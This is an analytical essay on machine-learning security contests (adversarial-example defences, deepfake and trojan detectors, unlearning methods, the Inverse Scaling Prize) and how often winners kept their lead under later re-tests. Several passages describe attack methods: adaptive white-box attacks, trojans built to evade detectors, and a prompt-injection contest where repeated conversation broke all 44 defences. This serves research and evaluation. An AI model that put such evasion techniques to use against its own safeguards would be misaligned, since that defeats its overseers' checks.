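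Seif's method was the most closely fitted to the contest data. The forget set contained people from only two of the ten age groups, nearly all from the largest. During repair, Seif gave photographs from that group 20 times the weight of other photographs.

### A costlier evaluation on the same faces

After the contest, Triantafillou and colleagues re-tested seven of the top eight entries, leaving out the fifth because they could not reproduce it. They again made a new split of the photographs. In the most thorough version, they repeated the evaluation 20 times, each time with 1,024 new original models and 1,024 new retrained ones. The contest had used one original model and 512 retrained ones.

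The methods ranked in the same order in this version and in several that used less compute. The contest's own procedure gave a different order because it underrated Fanchuan. The stable ranking is therefore good evidence that the later evaluations were reliable, but weaker evidence that the contest ranked its entries correctly.

Sebastian's method, which had come fourth, was the best at forgetting. It also lost the most once the score took accuracy into account, as one might expect of a method that resets 99% of the weights. The eighth-placed method, from a team called Forget, was second best at forgetting. It left very few photographs with an $\varepsilon$ above 4, and other leading methods left more, so someone who cared most about the worst cases might have preferred it to those methods.

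Several of the contest methods beat all five published methods in the comparison, both on forgetting alone and on the final score. To make the comparison fairer, the organisers tuned the older methods for the contest score, trying up to 27 combinations of settings for each. They acknowledge that the contest methods still had a strong advantage, because their designers had spent the contest improving that score. The older methods may have been built for other purposes.

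### From faces to handwriting

The organisers then tried the methods on handwritten letters and digits from many writers. They kept the new task as close to the old one as they could, with the same type of network, about the same number of images and a forget set of 467 images by writers who did not appear in the retain set. But the new task had 62 categories instead of ten. They ran each method with its contest settings and again after light tuning, typically trying three values for each of three settings.

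Fanchuan's winning method did not transfer. The organisers varied its three learning rates and found no combination that worked well. Sebastian's method was by far the best without any tuning, which the organisers tentatively attribute to its simplicity. Some contest methods still beat the published ones, but others lost to Random Label, an older method that trains the model on the forget set with random labels and then repairs it on the retain set. Seif's weighting could not be transferred because the team had written it for ten age groups, so the organisers ran the method without it.

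This failure occurred outside the contest's conditions. The organisers had warned in 2023 that the results might not show how well a method would work in other settings. They also note that a method might fail after light tuning but succeed after more. Another experiment suggests that the parts of the winning method depended closely on one another. When the organisers replaced the repair stage of two entries with Seif's, without retuning the rest, Kookmin's method improved slightly and Fanchuan's got worse.

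The need to tune a method is a bigger problem for unlearning than for most tasks. The organisers had to retrain hundreds of models to measure how well a method makes a model forget, but a company that wants a model without the unwanted data needs to retrain only once. If the company has to check and retune a method for every new dataset, retraining would be cheaper. Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method is practical only if there is strong reason to expect its performance to carry over to new data.

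### Seven contest methods on five datasets

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) tuned the methods much more. The researchers tested 18 methods, including those of the top seven teams, on nine combinations of five image datasets and two types of network. For each combination, they tried 300 settings per method and then applied the best to ten original models. They used only one of the fifth-placed team's two methods, the one that rearranges the filters.

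The organisers measured how closely each method matched the accuracy of a retrained model, and how well a simple attack could tell forgotten images from images the model had never seen. They sorted the methods into three groups on each measure. The table shows how often each method was in the best group.

| Contest rank | Method | Accuracy | Resistance to simple attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fanchuan | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
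| 2 | Kookmin | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 3 | Seif | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Sebastian | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 5 | Rearranged filters | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 6 | Amnesiacs | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| 7 | Sun | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| – | Training on the retain set only | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

The contest winner was in the best group less often than the simple baseline on both measures. It also resisted the attack less reliably than any of the other six contest methods. Cadet and colleagues conclude that the winner is less reliable across datasets and types of network, and recommend the methods that came second and fifth.

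The grouping obscures some large differences, which are clearer in the ResNet-18 results on two of the datasets. One is for another age-recognition task, the closest to the contest's own, and the other contains photographs in 100 categories. An attack accuracy of 50% is no better than chance.

| Model | Age: accuracy | Age: attack | 100 categories: accuracy | 100 categories: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
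| Original | 76% | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| Retrained | 76% | 50% | 55% | 49% |
| Baseline | 77% | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| Fanchuan (1st) | 70% | 50% | 55% | 54% |
| Kookmin (2nd) | 76% | 52% | 38% | 50% |
| Rearranged filters (5th) | 76% | 50% | 53% | 49% |

On the age task, the winner's method lost six points of accuracy while the baseline lost none. With 100 categories, the winner's method matched the accuracy of retraining, but the attack did slightly better than chance. Kookmin's method, the best overall in the study, lost 17 points of accuracy with 100 categories. It was consistently good, but in each of the nine combinations at least one other method beat it on both measures.

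The baseline's strong results should be treated with some caution, because the simple attack is weaker than the contest's and the baseline had the lowest forgetting score in the organisers' re-test. Cadet and colleagues also tuned every method to match the accuracy of retraining and resist the simple attack, not to maximise the contest score. The change of measure may therefore explain part of the winner's worse results, but not the failure on handwriting, where the organisers used their own score.

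### Attacks fitted to each example

A simple attack applies the same rule to every image. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that attacks fitted to each example are much stronger, and that the usual tests therefore overstate how much privacy unlearning provides. They also found that unlearning some examples can leave the remaining ones more exposed. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) also argues for testing examples individually, since models memorise some much more than others. The contest had already done this by computing $\varepsilon$ separately for each photograph, so its score was stricter than most tests of the time.

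Cadet and colleagues ran an attack of this kind on the methods that had done best in their first comparison. They trained 64 models on different samples of a dataset with ten categories and applied each method to ten forget sets per model, which gave 640 unlearned models per method. For every image, the attacker could then learn how a model's output looks after unlearning that image and how it looks if the model never saw it. Kookmin's method and the rearranged filters resisted the attack. The contest winner was not among the top performers chosen for this test.

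The attacker in this test knew which method the company had used but, like the contest's attacks, relied only on the model's outputs. Neither evaluation included an attack that looks for traces in the weights, or one designed to exploit a particular method's weak point, like the white-box attack that broke the 2017 denoiser. Cadet and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may expose methods that now look safe.

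## How often the winners' advantage vanished

The unlearning winner is one of nine contest winners whose methods were tested on data or against attackers clearly different from those their designers had prepared for. Six of the nine lost more than half of their lead over a simple baseline. The nine are a small, unrepresentative group, so six in nine is not a failure rate for contest winners in general.

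### Nine winners under changed conditions

The count includes winners whose methods were tested on a new kind of data or attack, with the results reported separately. Some of these tests came after the contest, and others were part of it. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, for example, the winner's score on unfamiliar internet clips was reported separately.

A winner counts as having lost its advantage if it kept less than half of its margin over a simple baseline in at least one such test. One contest reported no baseline, so that case is judged on the winner's own score and rank. The fourth column shows whether the test fell within the contest's threat model or, if there was no attacker, within its stated conditions.

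| Contest and winner | Original result | Result under changed conditions | Covered by the contest? | What the winner lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 defence: denoiser | 95% accuracy; baseline 77% | New black-box attack: 17%; baseline 22%. White-box attack: 0% | Black-box yes, white-box no | Absolute performance, margin, rank |
| 2017 non-targeted attack: momentum | 78% success; baseline 35% | Newer target models: 33%; one-step attack 29% | Yes | Most of its margin, rank |
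| 2018 defence: feature denoising | 51% accuracy; runner-up 41% | White-box attack on a sister network: 7.5%; without denoising 6.3% | No | Absolute performance, most of its margin |
| 2020 deepfakes: Seferbekov | Log loss 0.198 on actor clips; constant answer 0.693 | Internet clips: 0.661; constant answer 0.693 | Yes | Absolute performance, most of its margin |
| 2022 trojan detection: Exness | AUC 0.9998; baseline 0.737 | Trojans planted by another method: 0.997; baseline 0.603 | Yes | First place, by 0.003 |
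| 2023 unlearning: Fanchuan | First of 1,121 teams | No good settings found for handwriting; less reliable than the baseline on other image datasets | No | Absolute performance, margin, rank |
| 2025 identity cards: Sunlight | F1 0.991 on invented cards; baseline 0.807 | Real documents: 0.719; baseline 0.662 | Yes | Most of its margin, rank |
| 2025 synthetic video: Naples | AUC 0.93; baseline 0.74 | Compressed, resized or otherwise altered video: 0.82; baseline 0.64 | Yes | Nothing beyond a general fall in scores |
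| 2026 degraded deepfakes: ShallowReal | AUC 0.922 | New fakes and new damage: 0.917 | Yes | Nothing |

Four of the six winners that lost their advantage did so under conditions that the contest covered. These were the 2017 denoiser, the momentum attack, Seferbekov's detector and Sunlight's. The other two, the 2018 defence and the unlearning method, lost their advantage only in tests outside those conditions.

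The count of six depends on how a loss is defined. If the baseline must catch up completely, only two of the nine winners lost their advantage, the 2017 denoiser and the unlearning method. The 2018 defence kept a lead of about one point, which is too small to be sure of. The momentum attack is the most debatable of the six, because much of its contest margin came from using eight source models. But the gain from momentum itself shrank from 26 percentage points in one of the designers' own tests to 11 in the 2026 comparison. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is rough. Without the momentum attack, the count would be five of eight.

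The count excludes the TrojAI detectors because the programme's final report describes groups of successful entries and does not name one winner per round. It also excludes the winner of the 2023 trojan contest because nobody has published a test of it under other conditions.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize have also been re-tested on later models, though they were tasks rather than solutions. Language models usually improve as developers make them larger and train them on more text, and the prize offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. According to *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), entrants submitted at least 300 examples per task and showed the pattern on GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran each task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case an entrant had picked examples that exploited the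 quirks of one family of models.

The contest drew 99 submissions in two rounds, and eleven won third prizes of $5,000 each. The organisers awarded no second or grand prize, in particular because many tasks did not adequately show real-world consequences.

In Memo Trap, one of the winning tasks, the model has to end a famous saying with an unexpected word, and larger models more often gave the familiar ending. In Hindsight Neglect, another winner, the model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In the prompt's examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The final question breaks this pattern, for instance with a foolish bet that pays off, and larger models more often judged the bet by its outcome.

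In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) at Google soon repeated the test on the PaLM family of models, using the organisers' prompts and scoring. The largest PaLM model had used about five times as much computation in training as any model in the contest. Only four of the 11 tasks kept the inverse pattern. On six, performance fell and then rose again as models grew, which they call U-shaped scaling, and on one it improved throughout. The table shows accuracy for some of the tasks, with model size in billions of parameters. Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. In Repetitive Algebra, the model solves a simple equation after seeing many others with the same answer and one with a different answer.

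| Task | 1 | 8 | 62 | 540 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | Inverse |
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% | Positive |
| Average of the ten tasks scored by accuracy | 52.7% | 36.5% | 40.3% | 55.9% | U-shaped |

The U-shaped label covers very different results. On Hindsight Neglect the largest model did far better than the smallest, while on Memo Trap it regained only part of the performance lost at the middle sizes. The largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on eight of the 11 tasks. One of these, a logic task called Modus Tollens, is weak evidence because the correct answer is always "Yes". The smallest model scored 100% on it, but may simply have tended to answer "Yes".

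Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task, such as completing the saying from memory. In their account, small models can do neither task, medium ones do the distractor, and large ones can ignore it. They did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that none of the four remaining tasks kept the inverse pattern when the prompt included one solved example.

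Later evidence is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues obtained GPT-4 results for five tasks. GPT-4 did well on three, including one on which PaLM had kept getting worse, but it scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) followed Pythia, a family of open models, through training. Performance on Memo Trap, Hindsight Neglect and a third prize task fell as training went on, and fell further in the larger models, even though larger models did better overall.

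The most recent re-test, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), varied how long models reasoned before answering, rather than model size. It ran nine of the prize tasks on three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. Performance mostly stayed level or improved with longer reasoning, and all three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens. Memo Trap was again an exception, since Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on it with extended reasoning than without. Newer models can do some of these tasks almost perfectly, but the study does not show whether larger models still do worse than smaller ones.

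The 11 tasks don't belong in the count of nine because they demonstrate a weakness and have no baseline to beat. If the pattern disappears on later models, those models have improved. PaLM was also larger than any model in the contest, so its results don't contradict the prize decisions, but they show that a trend across the models available during a contest may reverse in the next generation.

### Base rates from ordinary contests

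Winners of ordinary machine-learning contests might lose their advantage just as often. Three large studies provide evidence on this, though each measures a different kind of loss.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) looked for overfitting to the test set in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They compared every submission's public score with its private score, which stayed hidden until the competition ended. If teams had overfitted, public scores would have kept rising while private scores levelled off.

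The winners' advantage rarely vanished. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, private scores closely followed public ones. In the other, the public and private test sets contained different kinds of data. Among the top tenth of submissions, which had the most opportunity to overfit, the gap between public and private scores was typically less than one percentage point. Two more competitions had larger gaps among the leaders. One used brain recordings from only seven people, and the other had a public test set of 90 examples.

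Individual teams can still overfit badly. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* describes a Kaggle contest on Higgs boson data in which the team leading the public ranking had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. That team finished eighth on the private test set, and later resampling of the data showed that the winner's first place was solid.

Overfitting to the test set therefore cannot explain much of the losses in the table of nine winners, which are mostly tens of points. Direct checks in safety contests support this. TrojAI's evaluators found no sign of overfitting in their holdout models, and Seferbekov's detector scored almost as well on new actor clips as the best public entry had on the leaderboard.

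The re-test of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, concerns fresh data collected by the same procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues divide such a fall into three parts. If $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are a model's error rates on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are its error rates on the full populations behind them, then

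$$L_{S'}-L_S=\underbrace{(L_D-L_S)}_{\text{overfitting to the test set}}+\underbrace{(L_{D'}-L_D)}_{\text{change in the data}}+\underbrace{(L_{S'}-L_{D'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, chance accounts for about one point at most. Separating the other two parts requires results from many models. The most accurate models lost the least, which is evidence against overfitting. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, because researchers had tuned them on the old test set after years of earlier results. On CIFAR-10, new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points. Two models that scored 95% and 90% on the old pictures would score about 88% and 79% on the new ones, so a five-point lead would grow to more than eight.

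A fall in absolute performance is therefore normal even under mild changes, and is weak evidence about a particular winner. Losing the margin over a simple method is much less common, at least for image classifiers on fresh data, so the count of nine is based on that margin.

The third study, by Maier-Hein and colleagues, surveyed 150 medical-imaging contests with 549 tasks, and re-ranked the entries in 56 tasks from 2015 that involved outlining structures in scans. First place was stable in 21% of those 56 tasks under the most common measure, but in only 11% and 9% under two others. In one task, two-thirds of the losing teams could each have won if the organisers had left out a single test case, though not the same one for every team. Rankings also changed depending on which expert had drawn the reference outlines. Across all 549 tasks, the median test set had 20 cases, so chance could easily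 have affected the order.

Winners in such contests can lose first place even when conditions stay the same. The count of nine therefore excludes small changes in rank. For example, the 2022 trojan detector that fell behind two others by 0.003 counts as having kept its advantage.

None of the three studies tested ordinary winners against an attacker or on data chosen to be different in kind from the contest data. The studies help rule out overfitting and chance as explanations for the large losses, but they do not show whether safety contests produce less durable winners than other contests.

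### Which winners get a second test

Researchers chose to re-test four of the nine winners after the contest: the momentum attack, the two defences and the unlearning method. All four lost more than half of their margin. The organisers tested the other five under changed conditions as part of the contest, and only two of those lost more than half of their margin.

Selection probably explains part of this difference. It is easier to publish an attack that breaks a well-known defence than a finding that the defence still works, so researchers have reason to pick defences they expect to break. Released code, like the denoiser's, makes a winner easier to attack. Some re-testers also had their own method to promote, such as a new attack or a rival form of training.

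A winner that several groups test also has more chances to fail, because one bad result is enough under the counting rule. The denoiser kept its lead in a 2018 black-box test and lost it in another a year later. If research had stopped after the first test, the denoiser would have counted as a success under the contest's own threat model. The three winners that kept their advantage have not been examined as closely, and no one has published an adaptive attack on any of them.

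Organisers' own tests are less open to this kind of selection, because they score every entry in the test, however well it is expected to do. But they tend to overstate how well winners transfer, because in four of the five contests the results under changed conditions helped decide who won. An entry that did badly under those conditions was less likely to finish first. The public leader of the 2026 deepfake contest and the entry that did best on actor clips among the five 2020 winners both finished third after doing worse on unfamiliar material. If organisers had picked winners on familiar data alone, more winners would probably have lost their advantage.

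Failures can also go unreported, because a company that tries a winning method and drops it as useless has little reason to publish the result. Some entries are also hard to rerun. Old TrojAI detectors could not open newer model files, and the organisers of the unlearning contest could not reproduce the fifth-placed entry.

At least ten other winners in the same groups of contests seem to have no published re-test. They are the winners of three other tracks of the 2022 trojan contest, both subtracks of the 2023 one, the spacecraft contest and the 2024 search for triggers in chat models, along with three prompt-injection defences. Re-testing these ten would put the share of losses among the 19 winners between 32% (6/19), if all ten kept their advantage, and 84% (16/19), if all ten lost it.

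That range is too wide to be useful, and it covers only well-documented contests. Even if the nine re-tested winners were a random sample, six losses would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 93% (95% confidence interval). A single rate would also combine very different kinds of loss. The 2018 defence lost nearly all of its margin to attackers with full access to the model, which were outside the contest's stated scope. Sunlight's detector lost most of its lead on the real documents that made up 70% of its contest score.

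## What the winners that transferred had in common

Of the nine winners tested under changed conditions, three kept most of their lead: Exness's trojan detector and two recent detectors of fake images and video, from ShallowReal and the University of Naples. Six features could plausibly explain why some winning methods transfer. Three successes are too few to confirm any of the six, but counterexamples can show which ones don't hold in general. The feature that fits best is hidden data that the organisers deliberately made different from the released data, though it has two counterexamples.

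### Why attacks should outlast defences

The momentum attack is the main example of a winning attack that transferred. Researchers still build on it nine years after it won, whereas white-box attacks took less than a year to defeat the denoiser that won the same contest's defence track.

There is a general reason to expect this. An attack is useful if it works somewhere, while a defence has to hold everywhere, including against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Let $s(a,d)$ be the share of images on which attack $a$ fools defence $d$. If we judge a defence by its worst result and an attack by its best, the two measures are

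$$\text{protection}(d)=1-\max_{a\in A}s(a,d),\qquad \text{reach}(a)=\max_{d\in D}s(a,d)$$

Even if an attack and a defence were equally good on the day of the contest, only the defence could get worse with time, because new attacks added to $A$ can lower its protection but never raise it. New defences added to $D$ can only extend the attack's reach or leave it unchanged.

However, the 2017 organisers ranked attacks by their average over all defences, and an average can fall when new models join the comparison. The momentum attack can therefore remain in use and still be one of the six winners that lost most of their margin. It is the only attack among the nine winners, and the three that kept their advantage were all detectors, a kind of defence. The count therefore doesn't support this explanation, although the attack's long use gives it some support.

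The asymmetry also has exceptions. It assumes that the attacker moves last, but someone who plants a trojan has to commit first. The trojan is already in the weights when the defender examines the model, and the defender can look for any trace it left. In the 2022 contest, the runner-up in the attackers' track had designed trojans that evaded the organisers' detectors, yet two entries in the final round detected trojans made with the same method perfectly. (The defender's position is not quite the attacker's in reverse, because running more detectors also produces more false alarms.)

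Attackers also need the chance to try again. In the 2024 prompt-injection contest, attackers extracted a secret in only 4% of conversations, but they could keep talking and eventually broke all 44 defences. The 2017 attackers had one attempt per image and no feedback, and every targeted attack failed completely against at least one defence.

An attack that researchers use to test defences also has to be strong, because a failed attack proves little. *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (2020) found that M-PGD, apparently a momentum version of projected gradient descent, was ineffective against adversarially trained networks with the 2018 winner's denoising blocks. A better attack left one of those networks with 7.5% accuracy, so anyone who had relied on M-PGD alone would have overrated them.

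Finally, a mathematical proof can show that a defence will withstand future attacks, as long as they stay within the proof's assumptions. Kurakin and colleagues call this the ideal but note that neural networks are difficult to analyse this way.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training is the most direct response to the asymmetry, because the developer searches for the most damaging change before an attacker does. Athalye and colleagues examined nine published defences, and the only two they could not break were forms of adversarial training. The stronger kept 47% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 when attackers could change each pixel value by about 8 out of 255. The 2018 contest winner gives this explanation some support, because networks like it kept some accuracy under the kind of white-box attack that completely defeated the 2017 denoiser.

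The same winner is also the counterexample, however, because it lost nearly all its margin in the white-box re-test. Adversarial training preserved some of its accuracy, but the network without denoising blocks had received the same training and did almost as well.

Adversarial training also has to use a strong attack. Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A better attack reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The designers had trained the model against a comparatively weak attack, which left it vulnerable to the stronger one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem in many later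 defences that add something to adversarial training.

Worst-case training isn't necessary for transfer either. Exness transferred, and it relied mainly on summary statistics of the networks' weights. Among the nine winners, only the 2018 defence supports worst-case training as an explanation for transfer, and only in its absolute accuracy.

### Labelled examples and ensembles

A method trained on labelled examples of a threat may overfit to them. The denoiser was trained on images altered by 14 known attacks, Seferbekov's detector on Facebook's own deepfakes, and Sunlight's detector on invented identity cards. All three lost most of their lead. The Naples team had no training data from its contest and did not know which video generators it would face. It kept almost all of its lead when the organisers compressed, resized or otherwise altered the videos.

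This explanation has counterexamples in both directions. ShallowReal trained on labelled fakes made with a single face-swapping method, yet its score hardly changed on other methods. The random resizing that came second in 2017 needed no attacked images, but it did no better than the baseline when attackers no longer had a copy of the baseline. One winner supports the explanation, and the Naples team must have developed its detector on some data, quite possibly labelled fakes from other sources.

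The evidence on ensembling is more direct. When every attack had only one source model, the momentum attack lost most of its lead, while the gain from momentum itself shrank much less. Athalye and colleagues note a similar weakness in ensembles of defences, which are usually not much stronger than their strongest member.

Yet the 2018 defence failed even though it was not an ensemble. Xie and colleagues report that it used one network and one version of each image, without the averaging used by both leading defences of 2017. Ensembling can explain why a lead shrinks, as it did for the momentum attack, but not why a single network fails.

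### Several rounds and deliberately different data

Perspecta-PurdueRutgers provides the best evidence that facing varied conditions over several rounds helps solutions transfer. Some of its later TrojAI detectors also worked on older rounds, while TrinitySRITrojAI's last detectors did not, even though both teams had the same released models. The denoiser's team also had three development rounds in 2017. Repeated rounds give a team the chance to build a more general method, but the team still has to aim for one, and it can do well in the contest by replacing its detector every round instead. The support for this explanation comes from one team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, which is not among the nine winners.

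The last feature concerns the organisers more than the entrants. In five of the nine cases, the organisers tested the entries on data that differed on purpose from what they had released, and three of those five winners kept their advantage. None of the other four did. If the three successes had fallen among the nine winners at random, the chance of all three being in the group of five would be

$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}}{\binom{9}{3}}=\frac{10}{84}\approx 0.12$$

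That is weak evidence, especially since, with six candidate explanations, one could easily fit this well by luck. Selection also confounds the comparison, because researchers chose to re-test the other four winners after their contests.

Seferbekov's detector and Sunlight's lost most of their lead when the organisers tested them on data deliberately taken from a different source, which was the internet in one contest and real documents in the other. The three winners that kept their lead faced milder changes. ShallowReal was tested on new fakes from the same collection of celebrity videos, Exness on new trojans in the same kind of digit classifier, and the Naples team on videos altered by ordinary processing. These three may therefore have kept their lead because their tests were easier rather than because their methods were better.

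### Three ways to score a defence

The scoring rule can change which defence wins, even when the attacks and images stay the same. Suppose two attacks each fool a defence on half of 100 images. The organisers could average the defence's accuracy over the attacks, take its accuracy under the worse attack, or count an image only if the defence classifies it correctly under both. The 2018 organisers called the last rule, the per-image minimum, "all-or-nothing".

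| Images on which the attacks succeed | Average over attacks | Minimum over attacks | Per-image minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks: 1–50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One attack: 1–50; the other: 51–100 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| As in the row above, plus eight attacks that always fail | 90% | 50% | 0% |

Each rule fits a different attacker. The average fits one who picks a submitted attack at random. The minimum over attacks fits one who knows which single attack works best against this defence and uses it on every image. The per-image minimum fits one who can try every attack on every image and keep whichever succeeds. A spammer who can see which posts get through is closest to the third. Athalye and colleagues recommended the per-image rule for testing defences in general.

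According to Xie and colleagues, the winning denoiser had a per-image minimum of 13.4% against three of the five best attacks of 2017, and 0.04% against all five. The other two attacks came from the teams ranked fourth and fifth among the non-targeted attacks, so the attacks that did the denoiser most harm did not have the highest averages. An unofficial ranking modelled on PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, put the fourth-placed attack first. The attack's designers took this as a sign that it was especially effective against strong defences.

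Organisers who have already run every attack on every defence can calculate the per-image minimum with almost no extra computation. Others can't calculate it from the published accuracies, because it depends on whether the attacks succeed on the same images. The best worst-case score in 2017 was 53.6%, and that entry's per-image minimum could have been anywhere from 0% to 53.6%.

Under this rule, an additional attack can lower a score but never raise it, so a result against 48 attackers is not comparable with one against five. The rule also ranks weak entries poorly, and in 2018 many entries scored below 1%. Like the other rules, it covers only submitted attacks.

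### The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest

In September 2018, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, by Brown, Carlini and colleagues, mostly from Google Brain, proposed a contest that would remove most of these limits. Unlike the 2017 contest, it would have no end date, give attackers the complete model and its code, and let them submit any image.

*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) describes a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles, a task the organisers wanted to make as easy as possible for defenders. Attackers could use images such as photographs, 3D renderings and composites. Because there was no limit on the size of the changes, the organisers could no longer assume that an altered image kept its original label, so they planned to have several people judge every submission. An image would count only if all of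 them agreed that it obviously showed a bird or a bicycle. A bird riding a bicycle, for example, would not count.

A defence could also decline to answer. To stop it from declining everything, the organisers required it to answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images, all correctly. It could always decline on an attacker's image, but a single confident mistake would break it, so each defence would either pass or fail instead of getting a percentage score.

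Every few weeks, a review board would choose promising defences and offer a small prize for breaking each one. The first defence to survive 90 days after being chosen would win half of the total prize money. New defences also had to withstand every earlier successful attack, so a team could not win by bringing back an old weakness. The prizes gave attackers a reason to take part, since a defence in an open-ended contest may survive because nobody tried to break it.

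The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. Brown and colleagues expected many "uninteresting defenses" that would beat these attacks but fail against others, which they gave as a reason to hold the full contest. The scoreboard on the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* project page gives accuracy on the 80% of images on which each model was most confident. An undefended network scored 1.6% under one of the attacks and 4.0% under another. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained model that scored 100% under all three.

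Adversarial training may protect against only a few kinds of attack. A baseline for a simpler digit task, apparently also adversarially trained, scored 19.6% under small pixel changes and 0% under both other attacks, one of which only rotated and shifted the images.

The full contest seems never to have opened. The last status notice in Ecosyste.ms's copy of the project page is from April 2020, when the organisers were checking the winning warm-up entry and "preparing to launch". They last changed the code in September 2020, which was still the date listed on Good First Issue, another software index, in December 2025. So nobody knows whether any defence would have lasted 90 days, or whether one that did would have held up on a task with more than two categories.

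### What stricter designs cost

The 2017 contest already took a lot of computation. Each of the 107 defences had to classify about 725,000 attacked images, roughly 78 million classifications in total, and the organisers used 100 cloud machines for the final round. This work was automatic, but white-box contests also need people. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A white-box contest with 107 defences would need enough skilled attackers to study each one, or some defences would survive only because nobody had studied them closely.

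Strict rules may also discourage entrants. The 2018 contest drew just over 20 defences, about a fifth of the number in 2017, although the two contests differed in more than their scoring rules. A strict contest may also end without a winner. That would be a useful result for safety, but it would make it hard for organisers to rank entrants or award prizes.

A win would be stronger evidence under stricter contest rules. Scoring by the per-image minimum would have exposed the denoiser's weakness before anyone cited its win. White-box access would have done the same for the randomisation defence, which was claimed to withstand informed attackers.

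*Adversarial vision challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest with an intermediate design, in which attackers could send images to a defended model but saw only its final decision. This let them adapt to each defence without anyone having to hand over a model. It also put them in a position closer to that of a spammer facing a real filter.

### The case for narrow contests

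A narrow contest can be worth holding if its organisers state the threat model and people interpret the result within it. Athalye and colleagues ask for specific, testable claims, such as a stated accuracy against an attacker who has a certain kind of access and can make changes up to a certain size. A contest supplies such a claim and independent opponents who have a reason to disprove it. Kurakin and colleagues describe this as a middle ground between proving that a defence works and having its designers test it. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, which shows that designers' own tests can be unreliable even when they attempt adaptive attacks.

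A method that works only within its threat model may still be useful. A company that keeps its model private and limits queries faces conditions similar to those in 2017, and the denoiser kept its lead in the first black-box re-test. Narrow contests also produce material that later researchers can use. Xie and colleagues tested their 2018 defence on the best attacks of 2017, and the organisers of a prompt-injection contest replayed its attacks against a newer model.

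The threat model still has to be realistic. Athalye and Carlini note, for example, that many earlier schemes already resisted oblivious attacks, so doing so is not much of an achievement. Four of the six losses among the nine winners occurred within the contest's own terms, so a narrow threat model doesn't excuse them.
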